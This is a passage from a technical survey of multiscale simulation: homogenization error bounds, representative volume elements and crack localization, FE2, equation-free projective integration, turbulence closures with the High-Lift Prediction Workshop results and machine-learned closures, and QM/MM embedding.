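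Most patterns have no such formula. Mourrat (2019) explains in *An Informal Introduction to Quantitative Stochastic Homogenization* that $\bar a$ depends on how hard it is for heat to get around obstacles, which the proportions of the ingredients don't determine. For example, long square rods of the two materials, arranged in a checkerboard, have an effective conductivity of exactly 10 across the rods. But the two averages in the layered example are bounds for every pattern, so any half-and-half mixture of these materials has an effective conductivity between 1.98 and 50.5 in every direction.

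These are guarantees of the kind a safety proof needs, but the range is too wide for most design work. In the 1960s, Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman derived bounds that narrow it to between 3.8 and 40.7 for mixtures that conduct equally in all directions. Simple bounds are tight only when the ingredients are similar. For example, with conductivities of 0.9 and 1.1, the two averages differ by 1 percent.

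### How fast the error shrinks

Armstrong and Kuusi's basic theorem assumes that the pattern repeats exactly, that the smooth solution has bounded second derivatives, and that the conductivity stays between two positive limits, which rules out empty holes and perfect conductors. The root-mean-square error in temperature is then at most a constant $C$ times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The square root comes from the edge of the object, where the ripple doesn't match the temperature imposed on the surface. A more careful analysis improves the rate to $\varepsilon$, so halving the size of the pattern halves the error bound. Niu, Xu and Zhuge (2025), in *Optimal convergence rates in multiscale elliptic homogenization*, note that this rate is the best possible in general and doesn't require the conductivity to vary smoothly, so sharp boundaries between fibre and resin are allowed.

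The theorems are less useful for a guarantee than they look. They prove that $C$ exists and depends on the object's shape and the limits on the conductivity, but they don't give its value. They also bound the root-mean-square error, while a safety proof usually needs a bound on the error at the worst point.

For random materials, Mourrat instead assumes that the statistics of the material are the same everywhere and that distant parts are independent. The effective conductivity measured on a sample of width $r$ then scatters around the true value by an amount proportional to $r^{-d/2}$ in $d$ dimensions. In three dimensions, a sample ten times as wide has about 32 times less scatter. The scatter shrinks much more slowly in layered materials because they are effectively one-dimensional. If a coin toss decides whether each layer has conductivity 1 or 100, the resistance of a 100-layer stack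 varies by about 10 percent from one stack to the next, and reducing this to 1 percent takes 10,000 layers. In three dimensions the corrector stays essentially bounded, as it does in a periodic material, but in two dimensions it grows very slowly with distance.

Many materials have patterns within patterns. A composite laminate, for instance, consists of plies, and each ply contains fibres. The usual method averages over the smallest pattern first and then over the next. With two patterns of relative sizes $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the error bound is proportional to

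$$\varepsilon_1 + \frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}.$$

If the patterns are a thousandth and a two-thousandth of the object's size, the second term is one half and the bound is nearly useless, even though both patterns are tiny. The second term is small only when neighbouring scales are far apart relative to their size. Niu and colleagues shrink it to $e^{-c\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, by computing an effective coefficient that accounts for the ratio of the scales. But their proof requires conductivities that vary extremely smoothly, which excludes fibres with sharp edges.

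*Quantitative Homogenization of Elliptic Equations with Infinitely Many Scales* (Shen, Xu and Zhuge, 2026) extends the theory to an infinite sequence of ever finer patterns. If the finer patterns weaken quickly enough, the largest ratio between neighbouring scales determines the error bound.

### Representative volume elements and cracks

Real composites rarely repeat exactly, so engineers solve the cell problem on a *representative volume element* (RVE), a sample large enough to behave like the bulk material. Hari Sankar and Singh (2025), in *Representative Volume Element*, recount a test that Rodney Hill proposed in 1963. Imposing a uniform stretch on the sample's surface overestimates the material's stiffness, and imposing uniform forces underestimates it. If the two results nearly agree, the sample is representative. Periodic boundaries, which make opposite faces deform alike, give a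 value in between and work well on smaller samples.

This procedure breaks down when a material softens, meaning it carries less stress the more it stretches. Once one thin band is weaker than its surroundings, all further stretching concentrates there while the rest of the sample relaxes. Engineers call this *strain localization*, and it often ends in a crack.

Suppose opening a crack in concrete takes 50 joules per square metre. A cube with one crack across it then absorbs 500 joules per cubic metre if it is 0.1 metres wide, but only 250 if it is 0.2 metres wide. The energy per unit volume keeps falling as the sample grows, so no sample is large enough to be representative.

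Raisinger and Eliáš (2026), in *On representation of macroscopic crack in periodic fine-scale discrete mechanical models*, measured how much the choice of boundaries affects simulated cracking. They stretched 20 simulated concrete squares, each 200 millimetres wide, in 31 directions. Periodic boundaries force a crack that leaves one side to re-enter at the matching point on the opposite side. A slanted crack usually can't do this, so extra cracks form. At angles of 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, the squares absorbed more than twice as much energy as in the reference case, which made the concrete seem much tougher than it is. Looser boundaries made it seem less tough than it is, because short cracks ran along the edge of the sample.

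The best alternative shifts the neighbouring copies of the sample so that a slanted crack can continue into them. It gave one crack at every angle, and the remaining variation in energy closely followed the crack's length, which an engineer can correct for. But it requires knowing the crack's direction in advance. Raisinger and Eliáš assumed that the crack would run at right angles to the pull, which is reasonable for this simple loading but not for a structure under changing loads. Before any cracking, the shifted boundaries changed the stiffness by at most about 2.5 percent, so checking the stiffness would not have revealed how much the choice of boundaries affects fracture.

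Another remedy, the *crack-band* method, adjusts the softening law to the size of each modelled region so that a crack always absorbs the right amount of energy. *Strain localization in reduced order asymptotic homogenization* (Singh and Mahajan, 2025) applies this method to a simplified cell with only a few regions. It also discusses a separate fault of such cells, which can keep some false stiffness after the material has failed completely and so distort the stresses elsewhere in the structure.

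### FE2: solving a cell problem at every point

Effective coefficients computed in advance are enough for a material that stays elastic. The stress in a material that yields or cracks depends on its whole loading history, and no precomputed table can cover every history. The *FE2* method ("finite element squared") therefore solves the cell problems during the calculation.

An ordinary finite-element program divides a structure into small elements and computes the stress at a few *integration points* in each. In FE2, every integration point has its own cell with its own record of past damage. The program estimates the strain at each point, imposes it on the cell there and solves the cell problem. It then returns the cell's average stress and current stiffness to the structural model. If the forces on the structure don't balance, the program adjusts the strains and solves the cells again.

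FE2 requires a lot of computation. *Physically Recurrent Neural Networks for Computational Homogenization of Composite Materials* (Kovács, Maia and colleagues, 2024) calls it unfeasible for practical applications, and reports that a learned replacement for the cell cut the computing time of one problem more than 20,000-fold.

Pedrini, Conci and Ferro (2026), in *Process-zone condensation*, directly tested FE2's accuracy, which is rarely done. They simulated stretching a small epoxy plate, with a hole in the middle and glass fibres 17 micrometres thick, by 0.30 percent. FE2 used a cell 28 micrometres wide with one fibre in it. For comparison, they used symmetry to model only a quarter of the plate, with 385 separate fibres and 2.6 million equations.

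| | Small hole, FE2 | Small hole, every fibre | Large hole, FE2 | Large hole, every fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole radius, in cells | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Strain when the resin first yields | 0.225% | 0.28% | 0.225% | 0.263% |
| Strain when a fibre first starts to separate | 0.212% | 0.30% | 0.229% | 0.281% |

The force needed to pull the plate differed by no more than about 0.6 percent between the detailed model and FE2 for both holes. The start of damage differed much more. With the small hole, fibres began to separate from the resin at a strain about 40 percent higher in the detailed model than in FE2.

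The two models differ because the scales are not separated at the edge of the hole. FE2's nearest integration point was 1.2 micrometres from the edge, and the method treated the material there as an endless array of 28-micrometre cells. In the detailed model, the first fibre surface was 14 micrometres from the edge, where the strain is lower. Part of the gap may also come from the detailed model, in which resin replaced the four fibres that touched or nearly touched the hole. With the larger hole, the two models agreed more closely, as the theory predicts, but still differed by 23 percent.

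FE2 erred on the safe side here by predicting damage too early, whereas the periodic concrete samples erred on the dangerous side. The averaging itself doesn't determine which way the error goes. Both plates are models that leave out cracks in the resin, so the comparison doesn't show which is closer to a real plate.

Pedrini and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up the cell problem. They eliminate the part of the cell that stays elastic, which is an exact step, and check after each load increment that this part has stayed elastic. In eight of nine loading tests, the reduced cell matched the full one to about 11 digits, and the check correctly flagged the ninth. This is an excellent certificate for one component, but it does not cover the 40 percent difference, which comes from how FE2 joins the cell to the plate. The plate calculation ran only 1.5 times faster for glass in polypropylene,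 and almost twice as slowly for glass in epoxy.

### Measuring the missing part of an equation

Weinan E and Björn Engquist introduced the *heterogeneous multiscale method* in 2003. It starts from a coarse equation whose form is known but which contains one unknown quantity. The flow of a molten plastic, for example, must conserve momentum, but there may be no reliable formula for the stress. Wherever the flow solver needs the stress, it simulates a small box of molecules, shears the box at the local rate, runs the simulation until it settles and measures the average stress.

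The box can be far smaller than the coarse grid cell it represents. A box 10 nanometres wide in a grid cell one millimetre wide fills only one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of the volume. FE2 applies the same idea with a composite cell as the box, and some climate models embed a small cloud model in each grid cell. If the coarse solver is stable, the total error is roughly the solver's own error plus the error in the measured ingredient. The latter error depends on the box's size, its boundaries and how long it runs.

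The *equation-free* approach dispenses with the form of the coarse equation as well. The modeler only has to choose the coarse variables, such as the density of particles at each place. *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, which set out the approach, combines the following steps:

1. *Lift*: build a detailed state that has the current coarse values.
2. *Evolve*: run the fine simulation for a short time.
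3. *Restrict*: compute the coarse values from the new detailed state.
4. *Leap*: estimate how fast the coarse values are changing and extrapolate them over a much longer time.

The leap is called *projective integration*. In *patch dynamics*, the fine simulation also runs only in small patches of space, and interpolation fills the gaps between them. If the patches cover a tenth of the length in each of three dimensions, they fill a thousandth of the volume.

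### Ten steps instead of 110

Suppose a fine simulation contains two quantities that decay at rates of 1,000 and 1, and its time step is 0.001 because the first decays so fast. Reaching time 0.11 takes 110 steps. Projective integration takes ten steps, to time 0.01, when the fast quantity has shrunk to 0.005 percent of its starting value. It then uses the slope between the last two values to extrapolate ahead by 0.1.

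A slow quantity that starts at 1 is 0.891 after the leap, while the exact value is 0.896. After nine cycles the result is 0.354 instead of 0.372, about 5 percent too low, but the computation takes 11 times fewer steps. Extrapolating along a curve instead of a straight line would reduce this error.

The ten steps are necessary because a leap magnifies any disturbance left in the fast quantity. With ten accurate steps, each full cycle multiplies the disturbance by −0.008, so it dies out. With five steps the factor is −1.15, so the disturbance grows each cycle until it dominates the answer. The saving therefore depends on the gap between the rates, because the burst has to outlast the fast process and the leap has to be short compared with the slow one.

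### Bad lifting and the wrong variables

Lifting is difficult because many detailed states share the same coarse values, and most of them would never occur naturally. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2x + y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 1000\,(x - y),$$

where $x$ is the coarse variable. Because $y$ quickly becomes almost equal to $x$, the true behaviour is that $x$ decays at a rate very close to 1. A modeler who doesn't know this might set $y = 0$ at every lift. The slope at the start of the burst would then be $-2x$, twice the correct value. After ten steps of 0.001, $y$ has caught up and the slope is right to within a hundredth of a percent. This recovery is called *healing*. Even so, $x$ loses an extra 0.1 percent while $y$ recovers, and repeating this in every cycle makes the overall decay about 1 percent too fast.

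A poor choice of coarse variables does far more damage. In the two-variable example used earlier to explain memory, with $d = 1$ and $b = c = 0.707$, $y$ is no faster than $x$. If the program keeps only $x$ and resets $y$ to zero at each lift, a burst of length 0.01 is much too short for $y$ to recover. In every burst, $x$ decays at a rate of about 1, as it would without $y$, although the true long-term rate is 0.293. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the program gives about 0.00003 at time 10, while the true value is 0.027. Nothing in the output reveals this error, because each burst looks smooth and the bursts agree with one another.

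The right coarse variables aren't always obvious. In models of organisms that wander and reproduce, density alone may not be enough, because offspring appear next to their parents and form clusters. The coarse model then also needs a measure of how tightly the organisms cluster.

The leap also magnifies random noise. If each coarse value has a random error of 0.001, a slope computed from two values taken 0.001 apart has an error of about 1.4, and a leap of 0.1 turns this into an error of 0.14. Averaging 10,000 repeated bursts would reduce the error to 0.0014, but would take far more computation than the leap saves. Fitting a line through more of the burst reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

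E and Vanden-Eijnden (2008), in *Some Critical Issues for the "Equation-Free" Approach to Multiscale Modeling*, tested projective integration and patch dynamics on very simple examples. They found the general philosophy attractive but saw "severe limitations" in how the approach implements it. E co-invented the rival heterogeneous multiscale method, so this isn't a neutral verdict. Still, a coarse equation of known form provides some protection, since it can enforce conservation of mass or momentum even when the measured ingredient is inaccurate.

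Mathematicians have proved some error estimates for the equation-free approach. *Convergence of equation-free methods in the case of finite time scale separation* (2017) describes schemes that improve the lifted state with extra short runs before using it. Their error is of order $(\text{slow rate}/\text{fast rate})^m$, where $m$ is the order of the scheme. With a slow rate of 1 and a fast rate of 1,000, the estimate is 0.001 for $m = 1$ and 0.000001 for $m = 2$, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

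The paper studies a different remedy, letting both the old and the new coarse state heal. Suppose the current coarse value is $x$ and the program must compute the value $y_*$ a time $\delta$ later. It looks for the $y_*$ whose lifted state, after a healing time $t_{\text{skip}}$, has the same coarse value as the lifted state of $x$ after $t_{\text{skip}} + \delta$. In the example with rates of 1,000 and 1, both runs lose the same 0.1 percent during healing, so the error cancels. The result converges to the true slow behaviour as the healing time grows, even if the gap between the fast and slow rates is modest, provided that the fine system settles onto a slow pattern of motion that can be identified from the coarse variables.

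This would also work in the example where $y$ is no faster than $x$, but it would save no computation. One combination of $x$ and $y$ decays at a rate of 0.293 and another at 1.707, so a healing time of about 5 would be long enough to reveal the slower rate. But a straight-line leap could cover only a fraction of the slow decay time of 3.4, so each burst would last longer than the leap.

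## The turbulence closure problem

Homogenization and projective integration rely on scale separation, which turbulence lacks. The largest eddies behind a stalling wing are metres across and the smallest are hundredths of a millimetre, with eddies of every size in between. Large eddies break up and pass their energy to smaller ones, until viscosity turns it into heat. A coarse model has to cut this range of sizes somewhere, and the eddies just below the cut behave much like those just above it.

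### What averaging leaves behind

For air moving well below the speed of sound, the Navier-Stokes equations state Newton's second law as

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial (u_i u_j)}{\partial x_j} + \nu\nabla^2 u_i - \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i},$$

where $u_i$ are the three components of velocity, $p$ is pressure, $\rho$ is density, $\nu$ is viscosity, and a repeated index stands for a sum over the three directions. Designers mostly need the mean flow, so they write each velocity as a mean plus a fluctuation, $u_i = \bar u_i + u_i'$, and average the equation. The only term that causes trouble is the product:

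$$\overline{u_i u_j} = \bar u_i \bar u_j + \overline{u_i' u_j'}.$$

If a speed is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, its mean is 1 but the mean of its square is 2. The difference between the mean of a product of velocities and the product of their means, $\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i' u_j'}$, is the *Reynolds stress*, the momentum that eddies carry from place to place. It has six independent components, so the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) equations and conservation of mass give four equations with ten unknowns.

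An exact equation for the stress does exist. Multiplying the equation for one fluctuation by another fluctuation and averaging gives

$$\frac{D\tau_{ij}}{Dt} = -\tau_{ik}\frac{\partial \bar u_j}{\partial x_k} - \tau_{jk}\frac{\partial \bar u_i}{\partial x_k} - \frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\overline{u_i'u_j'u_k'} + \dots,$$

where $D/Dt$ is the rate of change following the mean flow and the dots are further unknown averages involving pressure and viscosity. The triple products add ten more unknowns. Their own equation contains products of four fluctuations, and so on without end, so at some level the modeler has to supply a closure.

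### The cost of resolving every eddy

The alternative is *direct numerical simulation* (DNS), which uses a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies. In a flow of speed $U$ and size $L$, the large eddies lose energy at a rate of about $U^3/L$ per kilogram. Viscosity can absorb energy at that rate only in eddies of size $\eta = (\nu^3 L/U^3)^{1/4}$, so

$$\frac{L}{\eta} = \left(\frac{UL}{\nu}\right)^{3/4} = Re^{3/4},$$

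where $Re$ is the *Reynolds number*. In three dimensions the number of grid points grows roughly as $Re^{9/4}$. A wind-tunnel model of an airliner at a Reynolds number of 5.5 million would need about 10<sup>15</sup> points.

*A Formal log(Re)-Cost Framework for the Engineering Turbulence Problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the total amount of computation grows for flow along a surface. The last column follows from the paper's formulas.

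| Method | What it resolves | Growth of cost | Increase from $Re$ = 1 million to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | every eddy | $Re^{2.91}$ | about 810 times |
| Large-eddy simulation (LES) | all but the smallest eddies | $Re^{2.72}$ | about 520 times |
| Wall-modelled LES | large eddies away from the surface | $Re^{1.14}$ | about 14 times |
| RANS | the mean flow | $\log Re$ | about 1.2 times |

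### Eddy viscosity and the Spalart-Allmaras model

Most RANS models use an idea that Joseph Boussinesq proposed in 1877. Eddies mix momentum somewhat as molecules do, so the closure treats them as an extra viscosity $\nu_t$:

$$\tau_{ij} = \tfrac{2}{3}K\delta_{ij} - 2\nu_t \bar S_{ij}.$$

Here $K$ is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per kilogram, $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar S_{ij}$ is the rate at which the mean flow stretches and shears the fluid. The analogy is weak because a molecule in air travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, while an eddy can be as wide as the layer it mixes.

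Aircraft engineers often compute $\nu_t$ with a model that Philippe Spalart and Steven Allmaras published in 1992. It follows a single quantity $\tilde\nu$, which equals $\nu_t$ except very close to a wall:

$$\frac{D\tilde\nu}{Dt} = \underbrace{c_{b1}\tilde S\tilde\nu}_{\text{growth}} - \underbrace{c_{w1}f_w\left(\frac{\tilde\nu}{d}\right)^2}_{\text{destruction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\nabla\cdot\big((\nu+\tilde\nu)\nabla\tilde\nu\big) + c_{b2}|\nabla\tilde\nu|^2\Big]}_{\text{spreading}}.$$

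$\tilde S$ measures how fast the mean flow rotates, $d$ is the distance to the nearest wall, $f_w$ is a correction function, and the other coefficients come from simple flows. One of these flows gives the *law of the wall*. Where air flows smoothly along a surface, its mean speed at height $y$ is

$$\bar u = u_\tau\left[\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{y\,u_\tau}{\nu} + 5\right], \qquad \kappa \approx 0.41,$$

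where $u_\tau$ is the square root of the surface friction divided by the density. In this layer $\tilde\nu = \kappa u_\tau y$, $\tilde S = u_\tau/\kappa y$ and $f_w = 1$. Substituting them into the model shows that the three terms balance only if

$$c_{w1} = \frac{c_{b1}}{\kappa^2} + \frac{1 + c_{b2}}{\sigma}.$$

A model that satisfies this condition reproduces the law at any Reynolds number.

The weak point is *separation*, in which air near the surface slows down, reverses and leaves the wing. This is how wings stall. Man, Jadidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling*, call Boussinesq's assumption reasonable for simple shear flows but inaccurate for many others, including separated ones.

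### Simulating only the large eddies

LES averages over small regions of space instead of averaging away all the turbulence. This filtering leaves the same kind of unknown, $\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar u_i \bar u_j$, but now it represents only eddies smaller than the filter width $\Delta$. In 1963 the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed the closure

$$\nu_t = (C_s\Delta)^2\,|\bar S|, \qquad |\bar S| = \sqrt{2\bar S_{ij}\bar S_{ij}},$$

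with $C_s$ between about 0.1 and 0.2. The modelled part shrinks as the grid gets finer, so a crude closure does less harm than in RANS.

Smagorinsky's model drains energy from the resolved eddies at the rate $\nu_t|\bar S|^2$, which is never negative. In real turbulence, small eddies also return energy to larger ones. This *backscatter* can occur at up to about half of all points at a given moment, depending on the filter, although the net flow of energy is still towards smaller scales. A *dynamic* version estimates the model's coefficient from the smallest resolved eddies, and the estimate is sometimes negative, which represents backscatter. But a negative viscosity amplifies disturbances and can make the simulation diverge, so programmers average the coefficient or cut off its negative values.

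Near a surface even the important eddies are tiny, so ordinary LES needs almost as much computation as DNS. A *wall model* avoids resolving these eddies by calculating the friction at the surface from the velocity at a grid point slightly above it, usually using the law of the wall. For example, a speed of 50 metres per second one millimetre above the surface implies a friction of about 9.5 pascals. The standard wall model assumes conditions in which the law holds, so it is least reliable near separation and where smooth, *laminar* flow becomes turbulent. *Hybrid* methods instead use RANS close to the surface and LES elsewhere.

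### The High-Lift Prediction Workshops

Nobody has proved an error bound for a turbulence closure on a real wing like those for homogenization, so the evidence comes from experiments. The most useful record comes from a series of workshops, held in 2010, 2013, 2017, 2022 and 2024, in which engineers from many organizations simulate the same wing and compare their results, usually with wind-tunnel data. The wing has its slats and flaps extended for landing, and the engineers mainly try to predict its maximum lift, which determines how slowly the aircraft can fly. Overestimating maximum lift by 5 percent would make the predicted stalling speed about 2.4 percent too low.

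Some of the early disagreement came from how the models were programmed. In 2017, workshop participants ran 19 codes with the Spalart-Allmaras model on a simple two-dimensional test that had a known numerical answer. Rumsey reports in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* that only six fully matched it, so engineers who reported results from the same model were often solving different equations. By 2022, all but two submissions passed a similar test, but verified codes still disagreed about the full aircraft, probably because their grids were too coarse.

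Rumsey, Slotnick and Woeber report the 2022 results in *HLPW-4/GMGW-3*. Near maximum lift, the measured lift coefficient (lift divided by wing area and the pressure of the oncoming air) was about 2.52. In the table, scatter is about 3.5 standard deviations of the submitted values.

| Method | Lift coefficient | Separation on the outer wing | Scatter | Cost relative to RANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
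| RANS, fixed grid | median about 0.15 too low | usually far too much | 0.68 | 1 |
| RANS, grid refined automatically | 2.53 in a typical run | far too much | 0.15 | not given |
| Hybrid | 2.53 in a typical run | closer to experiment | about 0.15 | 10–15 |
| Wall-modelled LES | 2.54 in a typical run | closer to experiment | about 0.15 | 5–10 |

The RANS run that gave 2.53 lost too much lift on the outer wing and made up for it with too much elsewhere. Another RANS code gave 2.56 on a grid of 388 million points, with a flow pattern roughly like the measured one. On 550 million points it gave 2.51, which was closer to the measured lift, but it also predicted massive false separation. The finer grid would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the lift.

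Results away from the maximum were less favourable to the newer methods. At an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of 7 degrees, the RANS median was closest to the experiment, while the hybrids were 0.05 to 0.07 too low and wall-modelled LES was about 0.04 too high. Lowering the inboard flap from 40 to 43 degrees increased the measured lift, but most simulations predicted a decrease.

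In 2024, participants added the slats, flaps and engine housing one at a time to find out which caused trouble. Kiris (2024) reports in *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary* that many wall-modelled simulations came within 1 to 2 percent of maximum lift in blind comparisons. The grids had up to 11.6 billion points, still about 100,000 times too few to resolve every eddy. With slats but no flaps, six codes underestimated lift at 23 degrees by 0.8 to 3.9 percent. The most accurate one predicted too much suction near the fuselage and too little further out, and these errors partly cancelled. With the flaps added, every wall-modelled submission underestimated maximum lift by more than 2 percent.

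The plain wing, without slats or flaps, turned out to be one of the harder cases because the result depended on where the flow became turbulent, and even the finest grids were far too coarse to predict that. As participants refined their grids, the wall-modelled results drifted towards two different lift coefficients, about 1.02 and 1.08, and there was no experiment to show which was right. Ashton, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid RANS/LES TFG*, found that refinement could also cause problems, because on fine grids the function that keeps LES out of the near-wall layer broke down in two hybrid codes.

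The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) gives a preliminary comparison of all the methods. Near maximum lift, the scatter was 0.47 to 0.67 for RANS, 0.06 to 0.19 for hybrid methods and 0.15 to 0.19 for wall-modelled LES. Past stall, every RANS submission showed false separation behind the slat brackets, while every hybrid or wall-modelled LES submission showed a more realistic pattern. But the committee concluded that scatter near maximum lift had persisted over time.

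At a NASA workshop in May 2025, participants agreed that wall-modelled LES had made significant progress towards predicting maximum lift as accurately as certification flight tests. NASA's working target was an error of 5 percent. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) still lists serious gaps. Nobody had yet shown a true prediction for a representative wing that modelers had not already used for validation. The methods still required expert knowledge and were far from ready to replace flight tests in certification. AIAA, the aerospace society that runs the high-lift workshop series, has scheduled the next one for June 2027.

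### Closures learned from data

Because RANS needs so much less computation, many researchers have tried to improve its closure with machine learning. They train a model on DNS or LES data to predict the stress, or a correction to it, from the local mean flow. Man and colleagues report that such models usually do well on flows like those in their training data and can do worse than ordinary RANS on other flows. Research groups also used different tests, so it was hard to tell which methods were better.

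McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *The Closure Challenge*, set up a common test in March 2026. It has eight flows: four channels with hills of different shapes on the floor, three rectangular ducts, and a hump on a wall that NASA had studied. Entrants predict the mean velocity $\tilde{\mathbf U}$ at each of $N_c$ points in flow $c$, and the score compares it with the reference velocity $\mathbf U$:

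$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{8}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}|\tilde{\mathbf U}_i - \mathbf U_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}|\mathbf U_i|}.$$

The first three entries scored 0.0595, 0.0624 and 0.0779, so the best had an error of about 6 percent of the mean speed, averaged over all points. That is encouraging for flows with separation, but a small region of reversed flow could be badly wrong without changing the average much. Entrants are also allowed to train on flows similar to the test flows, such as those over other hill shapes, though not on the test flows themselves.

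In a narrower test in July 2026, Li and colleagues kept the shape of the flow fixed and asked whether a correction learned at a low Reynolds number, where accurate data are easier to obtain, would still work at higher ones. They let the growth coefficient $c_{b1}$ in the Spalart-Allmaras model vary from place to place and found the values that reproduced accurate data for flow over hills at a Reynolds number of 5,600. They then trained a small neural network to predict those values from two local features of the flow. One version kept $c_{w1}$ fixed, and the other adjusted it along with $c_{b1}$ to preserve the law of the wall.

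At a Reynolds number of 5,600, the two versions performed almost equally well. At 10,595, 19,000 and 37,000, the unconstrained version's error grew and its separated region became unrealistically short, while the constrained version's error stayed nearly constant. This difference was barely visible in the training data. The correction transferred to higher Reynolds numbers because it was constrained by physics the researchers already knew. The highest Reynolds number tested was still more than a hundred times lower than that of the 2022 workshop wing.

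### Whether a local closure exists to be learned

Girimaji (2026), in *AI Meets Turbulence Modeling*, argues that more data and better algorithms cannot produce a universal closure for many important flows. The exact stress depends on the earlier mean flow in the surrounding region, through a memory term like the one in the Mori-Zwanzig equation. How much this matters depends on the ratio

$$\frac{SK}{\epsilon} = \frac{K/\epsilon}{1/S},$$

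where $S$ is the strain rate of the mean flow and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which turbulence loses energy to heat. Turbulence forgets its past in a time of about $K/\epsilon$, and the mean flow deforms it in a time of about $1/S$. When the ratio is small, the past fades quickly and a local closure can work. When it is large, eddies live long enough for their structure to depend on the shape of the body and the way the flow started.

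Two flows can then have identical local conditions but different stresses. Suppose the stress is 1 in the first flow and 3 in the second. A model that receives only the local conditions must give the same answer for both. The answer with the smallest mean squared error is 2, which is wrong by 1 in each flow. Adding a third flow with the same local conditions and a stress of 8 changes that answer to 4 and raises the root-mean-square error from 1 to 2.9. More varied training data therefore makes the model worse. For such flows at high Reynolds number, Girimaji recommends resolving the large, long-lived eddies and modelling only the rest.

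The constrained model of Li and colleagues extrapolates in a separated flow, but it isn't a counterexample to Girimaji's argument, because its training and test flows have the same shape and it doesn't have to fit conflicting stresses from different bodies. Li and colleagues also distinguish this task from generalizing across shapes. Their result does count against a stronger part of Girimaji's argument, that the memory depends partly on the Reynolds number. For this hill, a correction learned at one Reynolds number still worked at nearly seven times that number. The Closure Challenge does vary the shape, but it doesn't score regions of large and small $SK/\epsilon$ separately.

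The argument also has two gaps. Girimaji gives no threshold for $SK/\epsilon$, leaving that to future work, and the ratio isn't small even in the layer where the law of the wall holds, which is where eddy viscosity works best. Turbulence there gains and loses energy at equal rates and the shear stress is about $0.3K$, which makes the ratio about 3.3. A local closure probably succeeds in this layer because the flow changes slowly along the wall, and the turbulence at each point has much the same history.

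The other gap is that the averaging argument rules out only models whose inputs are local and omit what distinguishes the flows. The Spalart-Allmaras model already carries $\tilde\nu$ downstream, so its stress depends partly on what happened upstream. A learned model could carry more such variables. Girimaji replies that this memory of upstream conditions differs from flow to flow, so no finite set of training flows can guarantee the right answer for a new one. That is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it doesn't prove that every richer closure will fail. Rumsey is more cautious, and says it is unclear whether RANS has reached an "ultimate barrier" for separated flow.

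Large-eddy simulation (LES) still needs a closure at the wall, where local information may be enough. Ling, Hayat and colleagues (2025), in *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I*, trained a neural network to predict surface friction from nearby flow conditions, using simple flows as building blocks. On stored data from 140 cases, 67 of them from the training set, it beat the standard wall model in 90 percent of tests and kept its error below 20 percent in 98 percent of cases. In a running simulation, however, a wall model gets its inputs from the LES, and Ling and colleagues warn that errors in the LES can completely degrade even an accurate wall model.

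## Joining two levels of description in one simulation

Some simulations at the high-lift workshops used RANS close to the wing's surface and LES farther away. Chemists and materials scientists also combine models in one simulation, using a fine model where detail matters and a coarse one everywhere else. The main risk is error where the two models meet.

### Quantum mechanics for the reacting atoms

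The force fields that simulate proteins usually treat chemical bonds as permanent springs, so they can't describe a reaction. Quantum mechanics can, but it takes far too much computation for a whole protein in water. *QM/MM* (quantum mechanics/molecular mechanics) applies quantum mechanics to the reacting atoms, region 1, and a force field to everything else, region 2. There are two formulas for the total energy:

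$$E_{\text{additive}} = E_{\text{QM}}(1) + E_{\text{MM}}(2) + E_{\text{QM/MM}}(1,2),$$

$$E_{\text{subtractive}} = E_{\text{QM}}(1) + E_{\text{MM}}(1+2) - E_{\text{MM}}(1).$$

The additive formula has a separate term for the interaction between the regions. The subtractive formula starts from a force-field calculation of the whole system and replaces the force-field energy of region 1 with its quantum energy. It works with any pair of programs, but it needs force-field parameters for the reacting atoms. Sun and Ryde (2025), in *Reproducibility of QM/MM Calculations for the SARS-CoV‑2 Main Protease*, found that the two formulas gave results that differed by only 0.1 kilojoules per mole in the same program.

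The treatment of electric charge matters much more. In *mechanical embedding*, the force field handles the attraction between charges in the two regions, so the protein cannot distort the electrons of region 1. *Electrostatic embedding* includes the force field's charges in the quantum calculation, so these electrons shift in response, but the force field's charges stay fixed. *Polarized embedding* lets each region respond to the other but requires a more elaborate force field. In one program, switching from electrostatic to mechanical embedding changed a reaction energy from −114 kilojoules per mole to either −48 or −158, depending on which charges represented the quantum atoms.

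The boundary often cuts a covalent bond, which leaves an atom in region 1 with an unpaired electron. Most programs cap that atom with a hydrogen, called a *link atom*, that doesn't exist in the real protein. For a cut carbon-carbon bond, the link atom sits only about 0.4 ångströms (0.04 nanometres) from the atom it replaces. With electrostatic embedding, the replaced atom's charge distorts the nearby electrons far too strongly, an error called *overpolarization*. Programs therefore delete or move charges near the cut, but their methods differ.

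Sun and Ryde compared five programs on the reaction that attaches the drug carmofur to a coronavirus enzyme, using the same atomic positions, quantum method and 83-atom quantum region. The programs agreed within about 2 kilojoules per mole for the quantum region alone, but their reaction energies for the joined model ranged from −78 to −115 kilojoules per mole. That spread is enough to change the predicted equilibrium constant by a factor of about three million at room temperature. It arose mainly because the programs treated charges near the cut differently. Changing only this treatment within a single program gave energies from −62 to −114.

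### How large the quantum region must be

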